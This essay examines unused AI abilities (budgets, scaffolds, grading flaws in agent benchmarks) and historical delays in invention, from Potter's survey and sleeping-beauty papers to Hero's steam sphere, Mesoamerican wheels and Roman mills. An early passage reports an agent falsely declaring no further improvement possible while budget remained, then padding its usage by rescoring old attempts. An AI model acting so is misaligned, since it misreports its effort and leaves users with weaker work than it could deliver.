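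This is partly because the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time a person would need, so a small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the extra tokens needed for larger tasks from those used to improve the chance of success on a task of the same size. Only the second use makes AI more expensive relative to human work.

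Comparisons with people can also be unequal. On PaperBench, where participants try to replicate machine learning papers, people with or studying for doctorates scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr expects that agents from 2026 would use the extra time much better than the agents originally tested. AISI's results make this prediction plausible, but they don't measure performance on PaperBench.

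Extra computing time doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model AISI tried levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks that computing time helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and least when feedback is weak or missing. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a score can also stop rising because the test software limits the number of turns or ends the run after a fixed time. To check for this problem in its comparison of scaffolds, METR raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

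Extra computing time on each task can partly replace training. In MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model had to use roughly 25 times as much computation per task to match a larger one trained with ten times as much computation. The exchange has limits, since models with more training still reached higher scores at any budget. It also changes who pays, because a developer pays for training once, but somebody has to pay for the extra computing time on every task.

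An agent may also stop before using its full budget. In a June 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions that would make a smaller model produce poems that a hidden judge would score highly. It could ask the judge for scores, up to a fixed limit, and use them to revise its instructions. As the limit rose, the agent used a smaller share of it. When the scaffold kept returning its work with a message to try harder, in most runs the agent eventually declared that no further improvement was possible, with more than half of a 10,000-score budget left on average.

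Forcing the agent to use at least 95% of its budget didn't work well, because the agent used up its remaining scores by rescoring instructions it had already tested. Replacing the agent with a fresh copy whenever it tried to finish worked better, with the new copy given a summary and the earlier results. Together with general advice and a statement that near-perfect scores were achievable, this roughly doubled the final score. For GPT-5.5, the statement alone tripled the score at a smaller budget. These tasks may suit such methods unusually well, because the agent gets a score after every attempt and can keep improving its answer almost indefinitely. Still, the results show that giving an agent a large budget doesn't guarantee that the test measures what the agent can do with it.

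### When the scaffold does the work

A higher score is evidence of latent ability only if the improvement came from the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in their own test, ComtradeBench. The agent had to collect trade records page by page from a simulated online service that sometimes failed, sent duplicates or mixed in rows of totals, and then submit a clean set.

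Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8. The standard scaffold repeated failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, which left the models almost nothing to decide. The grading was also faulty. It checked the form of the submission but didn't compare the records with the correct ones, so a set of invented records got the same score as the true set.

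Zhang and colleagues then left these decisions to the models and graded the records against the right answers. Scores on a scale from 0 to 1 now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. When they changed only the grading, all the models tied, because the scaffold still did the same work for each. The zeros may reflect failed copying rather than bad decisions, since the new version required each model to write out the whole set of records itself.

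Running the scaffold without a model, or with a very weak one, is a useful check. If the score hardly falls, the score is weak evidence of the model's ability. Most cases are less clear. When a model uses a calculator, the calculator does the arithmetic, but the model still has to work out which calculation to do. The combined system can solve the problem, which could help someone who wanted to misuse it, but its success doesn't show that the model can do arithmetic unaided.

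Greenblatt and colleagues' rule that a prompt should bring out an ability without supplying it also works for scaffolds. Telling an agent that a high score is possible gives it no information about which poems the judge likes, so the resulting improvement must come mostly from the model's own search. Summaries of earlier work follow the rule if the model writes them itself. A search engine that finds the answer on a web page breaks the rule, although the model must still be able to choose the right search and recognise the answer.

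The medical experiments include a clear case of a scaffold hiding a model's ability. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the same model gave an answer in as many as 54 percentage points more of its runs with one scaffold than with another. But when Wang and colleagues looked only at questions that a model had answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by just 2 to 6 points. With a Qwen model, the ZeroClaw scaffold ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculation tasks. On the patient-history tasks, adding a check that an answer had been submitted raised the same model's score in ZeroClaw from 42% to 51%. The check contained no medical knowledge, so the model must already have been able to find those extra answers.

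## How long inventions wait: surveys of many technologies

Researchers can test an AI model for unused abilities by putting it into a better scaffold, but they can't run a similar experiment on history. Anyone who says that an invention came late therefore has to estimate when it first became possible. Most writing on the subject starts from a few famous inventions that seem to have come late. To find out how common long waits are, several people have instead worked through long lists of inventions, technologies or scientific papers, including those with no notable delay.

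### Potter's estimates for 166 inventions

The most direct attempt to measure how long inventions wait is a 2026 essay by Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics. He used a list of about 190 inventions from his earlier essay, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* The inventions come from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which includes only those with a profound and lasting effect. Potter kept those dated between 1800 and 1970, for which he expected good records.

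He then asked Claude when each invention could first have been made, and got estimates for 166 of them. The estimates assumed a workshop of the period with five years to build a working example. Claude gave each invention an "earliest plausible" date, when the workshop might first have succeeded, and a "straightforward" date, when it could have succeeded without much difficulty.

The choice of starting date can greatly change the length of the wait. Suppose a workshop might just have managed to build a machine in 1750 and could have built it easily by 1850, but nobody built it until 1870. The wait is 120 years from the plausible date but only 20 from the straightforward one.

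Potter found that 90% of the inventions appeared within 50 years of the straightforward date. About 30 of them (18%) had waited more than a century on average from the earliest plausible date. The gaps were shorter for inventions made after 1900. Inventing something between the two dates would have taken luck, money or unusual skill, so a long wait from the plausible date doesn't show that people overlooked something easy.

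The economist Alex Tabarrok calls inventions that could have come much earlier "ideas behind their time". In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, he finds Potter's results reassuring because most useful technologies seem to arrive soon after they become possible. For example, engines with enough power for their weight appeared around 1880, which made powered flight feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest. The Wright brothers flew about 15 years later, in 1903. The ideas furthest behind their time include the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete. Canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically, were also quite late.

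Tabarrok asks whether these exceptions have a pattern but doesn't propose one. A stethoscope is little more than a tube, so people probably lacked the idea rather than a material. His examples from 2010 included two methods, randomised clinical trials and experimental economics. Innovations for Poverty Action's *RCTs* (2010) quotes his suggestion that Aristotle or one of his students might have argued for randomised testing. A missing material can't easily explain why people took so long to think of a method like that.

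Potter's list consists mostly of devices, materials and industrial processes, so it is a poor guide to how long methods wait. The prompt "Let's think step by step" is a method, more like a clinical trial than an aeroplane, since it needed no new equipment once a capable model existed.

### How far to trust the estimates

Potter published his full prompt and Claude's answer for each invention, so specialists can check individual dates. Ideally, historians of technology would also date a sample of the inventions without seeing Claude's answers. Asking Claude the same question several times would show how consistent its answers are, but Claude could make the same mistake each time.

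Potter doesn't have estimates for 24 of the inventions. Even if all 24 appeared more than 50 years after the straightforward date, the share that appeared within 50 years would fall only from 90% to 79%.

Hindsight is a more serious problem, because Claude knows what each finished invention looks like. People at the time had to choose among many designs without knowing which would work. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reports that few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed. Penicillin's development was delayed by ten years, largely because people misunderstood its chemistry and medical value. An estimate that overlooks such confusion will set the date an invention became possible too early and overstate the wait.

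Potter also didn't ask whether anyone would have found the invention useful. Korzekwa points out that first versions are almost always of little practical value. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a short message, and it failed completely after three weeks. Korzekwa hasn't tested this pattern rigorously, and his sample favours technologies with clear measures of progress, but his examples show why a workshop that could have built a working version might still have been decades away from one that anybody would buy.

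These problems would mostly make Potter's waits too long. But like the case reports on AI abilities, his list includes only successes, which makes the waits look too short. If a thousand inventions became possible in the same year, and each then had a 1% chance per year of being invented, the average wait would be 100 years. But a historian looking back after 50 years would find only about 400 of them, with an average wait of 23 years. The rest would raise the average, but the historian wouldn't know they were possible.

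Selection could also explain some of the shortening after 1900. An electronic computer needed vacuum tubes that could amplify a signal, which date from 1907, so the ENIAC of 1945 could have been built at most 38 years earlier. Many other inventions of the period depended on recent components too. A list that ends in 1970 also omits any invention that became possible in 1930 but didn't appear until 2000. The trend alone therefore doesn't prove that better research and funding shortened the waits, though they may well have.

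A longer list doesn't remove this bias. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia, and the year each first worked. They excluded ideas and proposals that never led to a working version. This suited their aim of studying where innovation happens and how it spreads, but even a list this long can't show how many possible inventions nobody has made.

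### What it takes to show that an invention came late

Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, keeps a list of inventions that people say came late, including the bicycle, the flying shuttle, the stirrup and the wheeled suitcase. He doesn't endorse every argument that an invention on the list was late. In *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, he explains what evidence such an argument needs.

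Crawford first asks for a precise description of the invention. Hero's sphere and an eighteenth-century pumping engine both use steam, but they work differently and can't do the same jobs. He also thinks an invention has to be practical, so a machine that is too weak, expensive or unreliable for real use is only a demonstration. On this basis he dates the computer to ENIAC, which multiplied over 2,000 times faster than the electromechanical Harvard Mark I.

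He also uses the computer as his model for showing that an invention could not have come earlier. There was strong economic and military demand, and several people had already built working machines that were too slow. Vacuum tubes then made computers roughly a thousand times faster. The earlier attempts show that people wanted a fast enough computer but couldn't build one with the technology they had.

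Crawford says that showing an invention could have come earlier requires checking every part, material and manufacturing process. He missed a detail himself when he wrote about the first forerunner of the bicycle, which seemed to need only wood and iron tyres, both ancient. A reader, Nick Szabo, pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology that may have been essential for reducing friction. Claude could make the same kind of mistake in any of Potter's 166 cases.

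Even a real gap may need no special explanation, because inventors need time to hear about a new component, raise money and experiment. Crawford isn't surprised when a commercial product appears a decade or more after a key technology, or two or three decades after a scientific discovery. Many of the waits in Potter's 50-year range would therefore be normal. Crawford finds long gaps more surprising when an invention would have had an obvious effect on a major industry, as the cotton gin did, than when it offered mainly convenience or entertainment. He also expects longer gaps in places with fewer people, less education or less money for research.

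Crawford treats invention as partly a matter of chance. Strong demand and many capable inventors raise the probability of success in any given year but don't guarantee it. If every invention had a 2% chance of being made each year after it became possible, about 13% would still take more than a century, not far below the 18% that Potter found. Some of his long waits might therefore be due to bad luck rather than any particular obstacle.

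### Whether somebody else would have had the idea

Potter's earlier essay gives another reason to think that important inventions arrive when conditions are right. In 105 of the 190 cases, more than one person or team had described the invention or seriously tried to make it. In 72 cases, more than one succeeded or came close. For example, Elisha Gray was working on a telephone at the same time as Alexander Graham Bell, so it might have arrived even if Bell had given up.

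Ordinary ideas seem less likely than famous ones to have a second inventor. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks at broad collections of research instead of famous examples. Structural biologists usually submit their protein models to a shared database before publication, which shows when two teams were working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of scientists implies about a 2.5% chance that someone else would publish a given project first. The rate was far lower for US patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, which is about 0.02% of the patents from a comparable period.

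Clancy uses the figures for scientific papers to estimate what happens when a researcher abandons an idea. If somebody else has a probability p of publishing it each year, then

chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years = (1 − p)^20

With p between 2% and 3%, an idea that one person drops would have a 54% to 67% chance of staying unpublished for two decades.

This calculation is rough because it assumes that the probability stays the same every year, although a discovery may become easier as people learn more about the subject. It also treats all ideas alike, even though important problems attract far more people. That may be why Clancy's results look so different from Potter's. Potter chose inventions that changed history, and he notes that historians seldom write about the less important ones.

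Clancy gives a Cold War example of useful knowledge in one community remaining unknown in another for decades. Soviet and American mathematicians worked partly in isolation and developed different specialities. After contact resumed, Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked a Soviet mathematician about a problem he had been stuck on for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

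If AI abilities follow the same pattern, users will quickly find the ones many people want, such as better arithmetic, but may miss obscure ones for years. However, neither dataset includes AI models, and trying a prompt is much cheaper than running a laboratory.

### What happened after progress stopped

Another way to look for unused potential is to find a technology whose progress was stopped by some obstacle while the things it depended on kept improving. Once the obstacle disappeared, progress should have been unusually fast until the technology caught up with its old trend. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, searched for such cases because some people fear that AI would leap ahead after a pause.

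His essay for AI Impacts draws on two collections. One has 135 entries, most of them giving a technology's cost and the quantity produced over time. The other has 21 case studies, mostly of record performance. He searched several hundred graphs in all for cases that showed a clear upward trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then rapid growth back to the trend. He also required that better inputs had driven the later growth.

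The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War. The record rose in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first set the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and private buyers could get them more easily after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. Speeds rose extremely fast for two years after the 1963 record, but they didn't quite reach the prewar trend, and another pause followed.

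Record-breaking cars have little economic or military value. Heninger suggests that if they had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner, and progress would have been smoother. The case also fits the idea that long waits are more common when few people have a reason to try.

Alcohol prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, looked like another candidate. General manufacturing methods improved during those years, and producers in other countries kept working. But Heninger couldn't find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden drop in price. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, he also considered the growth of the US navy between the world wars, which looked somewhat similar. But the other great powers' navies showed no such pattern, and a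 navy's size depends mostly on international politics.

Heninger concluded that catch-up growth is uncommon after a pause imposed from outside, and he suggested several reasons. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that has stopped growing, and the workers are slow to return. The inputs may also stop improving if the paused technology was their main market. Jet engines kept improving because aircraft makers, rather than racing drivers, paid for their development.

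His search gives weaker evidence about how often catch-up growth happens under the right conditions, because he doesn't report how many of the technologies had an outside pause while their inputs kept improving. One partial match would show that catch-up growth is rare if there were 100 such cases, but it would show very little if there were only three.

He also set aside the graph that looked most like the pattern he wanted, which showed the performance of optical cables rising, stalling, and then rising quickly back to its earlier trend. Most new generations of cable had needed one important change, but the fourth needed three changes to work together. Because the technology itself caused the delay, the case wasn't a precedent for a ban. It is more relevant to latent abilities, since a model may also need several complements at once. It is a single case, but it fits the suggestion in *On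 Overhangs and Technological Change* that progress is more abrupt when several ingredients have to come together.

### Scientific papers that people ignored for decades

Scientific papers are easier to count than inventions, because each has a publication date and later papers cite it. Researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it gets little attention for years and then suddenly attracts many citations. Earlier studies used preset thresholds for how long a paper must sleep and how many citations it must then receive. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) proposed a score that needs no such thresholds.

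They draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year. Then they measure how far the paper fell below that line in each year:

B = sum, from year 0 to year m, of (L(t) − c(t)) ÷ max(1, c(t))

Here c(t) is the number of citations in year t, L(t) is the height of the line in that year, and m is the year with the most citations. Dividing by c(t) lowers the score of a paper that already had some attention. The "max" prevents division by zero.

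Suppose that a paper's citations in successive years are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The line rises by 2.5 a year:

| Year | Citations | Height of the line | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The total is 15. If the paper had received two citations in each of years 1, 2 and 3, its score would be 4.5. A paper whose citations rise along the line scores zero, and one that becomes popular early can score below zero.

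Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the year when the paper's citations are furthest from the line. In the example, that is year 3, just before the jump.

The score combines the length of the sleep with the height of the later peak, so very different histories can give the same result. For a paper with no citations before its peak in year m, B equals the peak multiplied by (m − 1) ÷ 2. A peak of ten citations in year 4 gives a score of 15, as does a peak of one citation in year 31. Measuring how long papers wait therefore requires the awakening dates as well as the scores.

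Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences. The scores ran continuously from low to very high, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. About 224,000 papers, or 1%, scored at least 33, and only 1,000 scored at least 318.

A 1906 paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces had the highest score, 11,600, and awoke in 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data, awoke the same year. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, which questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete, awoke in 1994, so its authors' reputations evidently didn't guarantee early citations.

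To check whether chance could produce such histories, the researchers shuffled the citations among a large set of physics papers, without letting any paper cite a later one. The highest score in the shuffled data was 30, while one 1951 paper in the real data scored 1,722.

Ke and colleagues say that delayed recognition is not exceptional, while *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls it "more or less rare". Both descriptions can fit the same data, depending on how high a B score must be to count as delayed recognition. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that users of B still have to choose a cut-off, although B has no adjustable limits.

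Many papers seem to go unnoticed until researchers in another field find a use for them. For about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network, for instance, went almost unnoticed for about 30 years. Then researchers in a new field, who were developing methods for finding groups in networks, used his data as a test case, and it became a standard example.

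The result also depends on whose attention is measured. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated B once from citations in papers and once from citations in patents. For individual papers, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.09, where 1 would mean that they ranked the papers identically. A discovery that scientists ignored may have been useful to inventors all along, or the reverse.

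Ke and colleagues analysed only papers with at least one citation, so their data leave out the papers that waited longest. This excluded 36% of the 35.2 million papers in the full database. Many of these were recent, and most may not have been useful. But some may contain valuable results that nobody has noticed, and the data miss these just as a list of inventions misses those that nobody has made.

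Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, recalls his earlier finding that the probability of a paper awakening falls steeply as its deep sleep gets longer. One likely reason is that the more useful papers tend to awaken early, so those still asleep after 30 years are less useful on average. A paper may also become harder to use as its methods and vocabulary go out of date.

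### What each survey counts as waiting

The surveys measure different delays, so their results can't be combined into one typical waiting time.

| Survey | The wait begins when | The wait ends when | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potter | A workshop could have built a working example | The invention appears | Things nobody has invented, and whether anyone wanted them sooner |
| Clancy | A researcher drops an idea | Somebody else publishes it | Differences in how important ideas are |
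| Heninger | An outside event stops progress | Progress returns to its old trend | Delays caused by the technology itself |
| Ke and colleagues | A paper is published | Its citations surge | Papers with no citations, and uses that nobody cites |

Potter's measure most closely matches the time an AI ability goes undiscovered, because it covers the period before anyone has made the invention. Neglected papers are more like the step-by-step prompts that AI Dungeon players found in 2020, which most researchers missed even though they were public.

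Most inventions on Potter's list had a short wait compared with the centuries in the famous stories. But his count ends when an invention first appears, and it may then take much longer to reach the people who could use it. Using a model of how innovations spread, Buera and colleagues estimate that barriers to adoption explain nearly nine tenths of the variation in output per person between countries in 1900. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that delays after invention had large economic effects.

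## Four inventions said to have gone unused: steam, the wheel, the water mill and anaesthesia

Potter's survey doesn't show what had to change before a particular invention came into use. For each of the famous cases, it helps to ask what already worked, what was missing, who had a reason to use the invention, and how quickly people took it up once the missing part arrived.

| Case | What existed early | What was missing | How quickly use followed |
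|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power | Hero's spinning sphere, first century AD | A different kind of engine, and cheap fuel where people needed power | About 100 engines in the 21 years after 1712 |
| Wheels in Mesoamerica | Small clay animals on wheels | Draught animals, and perhaps strong axles | Ox carts within a few decades of the Spanish conquest |
| Roman water mill | Working mills | Mainly the records of their use | Wide use by the first century AD |
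| Anaesthesia | Nitrous oxide, known to dull pain by 1800 | A convincing demonstration in surgery | London and Paris within ten weeks of the 1846 demonstration |

### Hero's steam sphere

Hero of Alexandria, a Greek engineer of the first century AD, described the sphere in a book about devices worked by air, water and steam. Keyser translates the passage in *A New Look at Heron's "Steam Engine"*. A fire heats a sealed cauldron of water, and a bent tube carries the steam through the lid into a hollow sphere. The sphere turns between the end of this tube and a pivot on the opposite side. Steam escapes from the sphere through two short tubes bent in opposite directions, and the recoil spins it, much as escaping air drives a balloon around a room.

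Modern replicas spin very fast. One that Bentley (2007), in *The Æolipile*, describes turned 1,500 times a minute on steam at very low pressure. The model builder A. Evan Lewis, in *Hero's steam engine*, reports 5,400 turns a minute, and he also measured how much work his replica could do. He connected it to a worm gear, a type the Greeks knew, in which a screw turns 44 times to move a toothed wheel round once. The engine then lifted 300 grams by half a metre in 15 seconds:

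power = mass × gravity × height ÷ time = 0.3 × 10 × 0.5 ÷ 15 = 0.1 watts

A labourer can sustain about 75 watts, so it would take 750 of these engines to replace one person. Lewis estimated that the water absorbed 781 watts of heat, which makes the engine 0.0128% efficient. At that efficiency, matching one labourer would take about 140 kilograms of dry wood an hour.

Lewis's appendix, *Calculation of the power required to lift a weight*, also gives a higher efficiency of about 0.08%, based on the amount of steam passing through the jets. But this leaves out the heat needed to turn boiling water into steam, which is much more than the heat needed to bring the water to the boil. Including it brings the efficiency back down to about 0.014%. The same correction reduces his theoretical efficiency for the design from 1.5% to about 0.25%. Even at 0.25%, the engine would burn some 7 kilograms of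 wood an hour to do one labourer's work, and somebody would have to cut the wood, carry it and tend the fire.

Keyser argues that Hero never meant to build an engine. The joint where steam enters the sphere must either leak or rub, and a sphere is harder to make than a cylinder. A jet of steam blowing on a wheel with vanes would have worked better, and Hero knew about water wheels and described a small windmill. Keyser thinks the sphere was an experiment meant to disprove Aristotle's claim that a moving thing must push against something outside itself. Aristotle held that a person sitting in a boat could never move it by blowing, however hard.

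Hero doesn't explain what the sphere was for, but a comparison he makes counts against Keyser's theory. He compares the sphere to a set of dancing figures that turned when hot air escaped from bent tubes inside a hollow altar. In the passage Lewis quotes, Hero says the air turned the figures by "meeting with resistance from the sides of the altar". He may have thought that the steam also pushed against its surroundings, in which case the sphere would have been consistent with Aristotle's theory. Keyser is more convincing on the design. Lewis's gearbox shows that engineers could have dealt with the high speed, but the sphere was still a poor source of power.

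### How the first useful engines differed

Renaissance scholars rediscovered Hero's designs. According to the British Library's *Ancient steam engines*, printers published several Latin and Italian translations, and later engineers drew on them. So Europeans could read about the sphere long before anyone built a useful steam engine. The engines that succeeded worked on a different principle.

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in England in 1698. An operator filled a closed vessel with steam and then cooled the vessel with water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed water up a pipe into the vessel. Fresh steam then forced this water further up. But the atmosphere can't push water higher than about 10 metres, and draining a deep mine would have needed steam at a higher pressure than the boilers and joints of the time could safely hold.

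Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 avoided high pressure by using a piston. Bret Devereaux explains how it worked in *Collections* (2022), his series of history essays. One end of a rocking beam held the piston, and the other held the pump rod. As the weight of the rod pulled the piston up, steam filled the cylinder below it. A spray of cold water then condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, which raised the rod.

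The atmosphere presses on each square metre with a force of about 100,000 newtons. Newcomen's first well-documented engine had a piston about 53 centimetres across, with an area of 0.22 square metres. A perfect vacuum would have given a force of 22,000 newtons, enough to lift more than two tonnes, though the real vacuum was partial. The engine raised about 45 litres of water by 47 metres twelve times a minute. Its power output was therefore about 4,100 watts, roughly 40,000 times that of Lewis's sphere.

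Greek engineers already made pumps with pistons, cylinders and valves. But Europeans learned how hard the atmosphere pushes only in the seventeenth century, through experiments with barometers and air pumps. Hero therefore lacked a key idea as well as a use for the engine.

### Whether Rome could have used a steam engine

Devereaux thinks the Romans were never close to an industrial revolution. Newcomen's engine burned so much fuel that it made sense only where fuel was almost free, and its jerky motion suited little except pumping, so the ideal place for it was a deep coal mine. Britain had such mines because it had so little woodland. By the year 1000, forest covered only about 15% of England, and the share kept falling. From the sixteenth century people increasingly heated their homes with coal, and once miners had used up the coal near the surface, they had to dig deeper, where the mines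 flooded.

Engine builders also needed strong, accurate cylinders, and Devereaux gives much of the credit for these to European rulers, who had spent three centuries competing to build better cannon. Steam engines could spread beyond mines only once there were machines that could use a lot of turning power. The spinning jenny of 1765 let one worker spin several threads at once, and manufacturers later drove spinning machines with water wheels and then with steam. Roman spinners used hand-held spindles, and Roman weavers couldn't have kept up with the thread from spinning machines. Devereaux writes that Romans given Newcomen's plans would have had to develop new technologies or cast every part in bronze, and would then have had no profitable use for the engine.

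Some of the conditions he lists were less rare than this suggests. Rome ruled Britain's main coalfields for more than 300 years, and people there burned some of the coal. In Spain, the Romans drained deep mines with series of large water-lifting wheels. Roman potteries, some of which could fire 40,000 pots at once, needed plenty of fuel, and Roman mills, saws and ore hammers needed mechanical power. Bronze parts might not have been a serious obstacle either, since Newcomen's early engines had brass cylinders.

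Not every early engine stood at a coal mine. Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, probably first had the tin mines of south-west England in mind. In 1722 an English engineer built one of Newcomen's engines for gold and silver mines at Nová Baňa, in what is now Slovakia.

But coal in Britain couldn't help drain a flooded mine in Spain. The Romans took most of their coal from near the surface, where mines needed little pumping, and used their drainage machines mainly in mines for other minerals. Devereaux accepts that they burned some coal and drained deep mines, but argues that they didn't do both in the same place. The Slovak engine shows that a proven design could find a buyer away from the coal mines, but by then coal-mine owners had already paid for the first engines and shown that they worked.

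Another possibility is that Rome lacked a way to spread ideas. Roman craftsmen already had presses for wine and olives, so they might have been able to build a printing press, and cheap books might have introduced more people to Greek mechanics. More people could then have invented an engine, but they would still have needed fuel and a customer. As Devereaux points out, the industrial revolution began only once and then spread, so nobody can compare independent cases to find out which condition mattered most.

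The usual explanation, according to Lewis, is that slavery removed the reason to save labour. Keyser doubts this because machines make slaves more productive too. Roman slaves in Spanish mines trod wheels that raised water, and slave owners in the American South adopted the cotton gin.

Once Newcomen's engine worked, it spread quite fast for such a large and expensive machine, with about 100 built by 1733. But steam took much longer to transform the rest of the economy. James Watt's engine came in 1776 and was efficient enough to be practical in places without cheap coal. Engines that could pull trains came in the nineteenth century. At each stage, engineers had to improve the machine itself. Hero's sphere showed that steam could move things, but the ancient world lacked useful steam power rather than leaving it unused.

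### Wheeled animals in Mesoamerica

The people of ancient Mesoamerica, which covers much of Mexico and part of Central America, knew about wheels but didn't have carts. In *Real smart folks but no wheel*, Amezcua describes their long-distance trade, professional merchants and two kinds of money. Plenty of people therefore had goods to move, and they relied on canoes and on porters who carried loads on their backs.

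The French explorer Désiré Charnay found a wheeled clay figurine in the late nineteenth century. Many people doubted that it was genuine until archaeologists dug up more at Tres Zapotes, in Veracruz, in the 1940s. The Archaeologist reports that about 100 are now known, from several parts of Mexico and as far south as El Salvador. Most represent animals such as dogs, jaguars, monkeys and deer, and some are also whistles or flutes.

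*Paul R. Cheesman presents evidence for knowledge of the wheel* describes a pottery dog and a pottery jaguar that Matthew Stirling found at Tres Zapotes in 1940. Eight clay discs lay near them, and each animal had two tubes attached to its feet. Wooden axles ran through the tubes and joined the discs in pairs, so each animal had real wheels and axles.

*Tula, and wheeled animal effigies in Mesoamerica* (Diehl and Mandeville, 1987) describes small wheeled figurines as the only common use of the wheel in the Americas before Columbus. The figurines may have been ritual objects, though people often call them toys. Cabinet reports that people buried some as offerings when building mounds, and the Bowers Museum says some seem too elaborate and well preserved to be toys. People had stopped making them by the time the Spanish arrived, so no eyewitness described their use.

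The best-supported explanation for the lack of carts is that Mesoamericans had no animals to pull them. Their domestic animals included dogs and turkeys but nothing like an ox or a horse, and llamas lived far away in South America. This doesn't explain why nobody built a handcart or a wheelbarrow, but wheelbarrows came late even in Europe and Asia. People there had wheeled vehicles by about 3500 BC, while the earliest evidence of a wheelbarrow comes from Greece around 400 BC. If people who already had carts took about 3,000 years to make a wheelbarrow, it is less surprising that Mesoamericans never did.

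Rough terrain is a weaker explanation. Much of Mexico is mountainous, but the Yucatán peninsula is mostly flat, and the Maya built raised stone roads there, one of them about 100 kilometres long. The Spanish conquest provides a partial test, because it brought oxen and mules to the same land. Within a few decades, ox carts were hauling goods to the silver mines of northern Mexico. But on the steep road between Veracruz and Mexico City, mules kept carrying much of the freight on their backs. Terrain made wheels less useful on some routes, but it can't explain why there were no carts anywhere.

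The remaining explanation is that a full-sized axle was too hard to make. The Roots of Progress lists an article which argues that the axle is the difficult part of a cart, because of friction, and that making a good one may have required metal tools. The axle and the hole it turns in have to be smooth and nearly round, and the wheel sticks if the fit is too tight or wobbles if it is too loose. A clay jaguar is so light that a crude axle will do, so the figurines don't show that their makers could have built a cart.

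This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Archaeologists could ask a skilled carpenter to build a handcart with Mesoamerican tools and test how far it can carry a heavy load. Failed Mesoamerican carts would be better evidence, as the slow machines before ENIAC were for the computer, but none are known. The Spanish conquest doesn't settle the question, because the Spanish brought iron tools and experienced cart makers as well as oxen.

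### Roman water mills

The supposed neglect of the water mill was mostly a mistake about the evidence. In 1935 the French historian Marc Bloch argued that the water mill was invented in antiquity but came into wide use only in the Middle Ages. Thirty years later the ancient historian Moses Finley used it as an example of how little the Greeks and Romans did with their inventions. Both could explain the neglect by slavery, since a society with many slaves seemed to have little need of machines.

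Their view fitted the written sources. In the first century BC, the Roman architect Vitruvius described a water mill in which a river turned an upright wheel and gears passed the wheel's motion to a millstone. A Greek poem from about the same time celebrates a mill that freed servant women from grinding grain by hand. But few other Roman texts mention water mills, while the Domesday Book, a survey of England made in 1086, lists about 6,000.

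Medieval landowners recorded their mills because they collected income from them, and many of those records survive, but most Roman estate records are lost. The Oxford Roman Economy Project therefore concludes that written sources alone can't show how common water power was in different periods. It also points out that early medieval texts mention many mills, but few archaeological remains are known. Archaeologists must have found only a very small fraction of the mills from that period. The same is probably true of Roman mills, so each one found may represent a great many that disappeared.

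Mills were mostly wood, which rots, and excavators didn't always recognise what was left. According to *Romano-British Watermills*, John Clayton found a stone water channel and millstones beside a Roman bridge near Hadrian's Wall in 1860, but nobody working there in the 1860s identified the site as a possible water mill.

The most impressive Roman mill stands at Barbegal, near Arles in southern France, where an aqueduct fed 16 wheels. *The hydraulics of the world's first industrial plant* (2020), from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, calls it the first known attempt in Europe to build a group of machines on an industrial scale. Fernand Benoit identified the ruin as a flour mill in the late 1930s, after Bloch's article but long before Finley's. The many smaller mills that archaeologists later identified are better evidence that water power was common, because a single huge mill could have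 been an exception.

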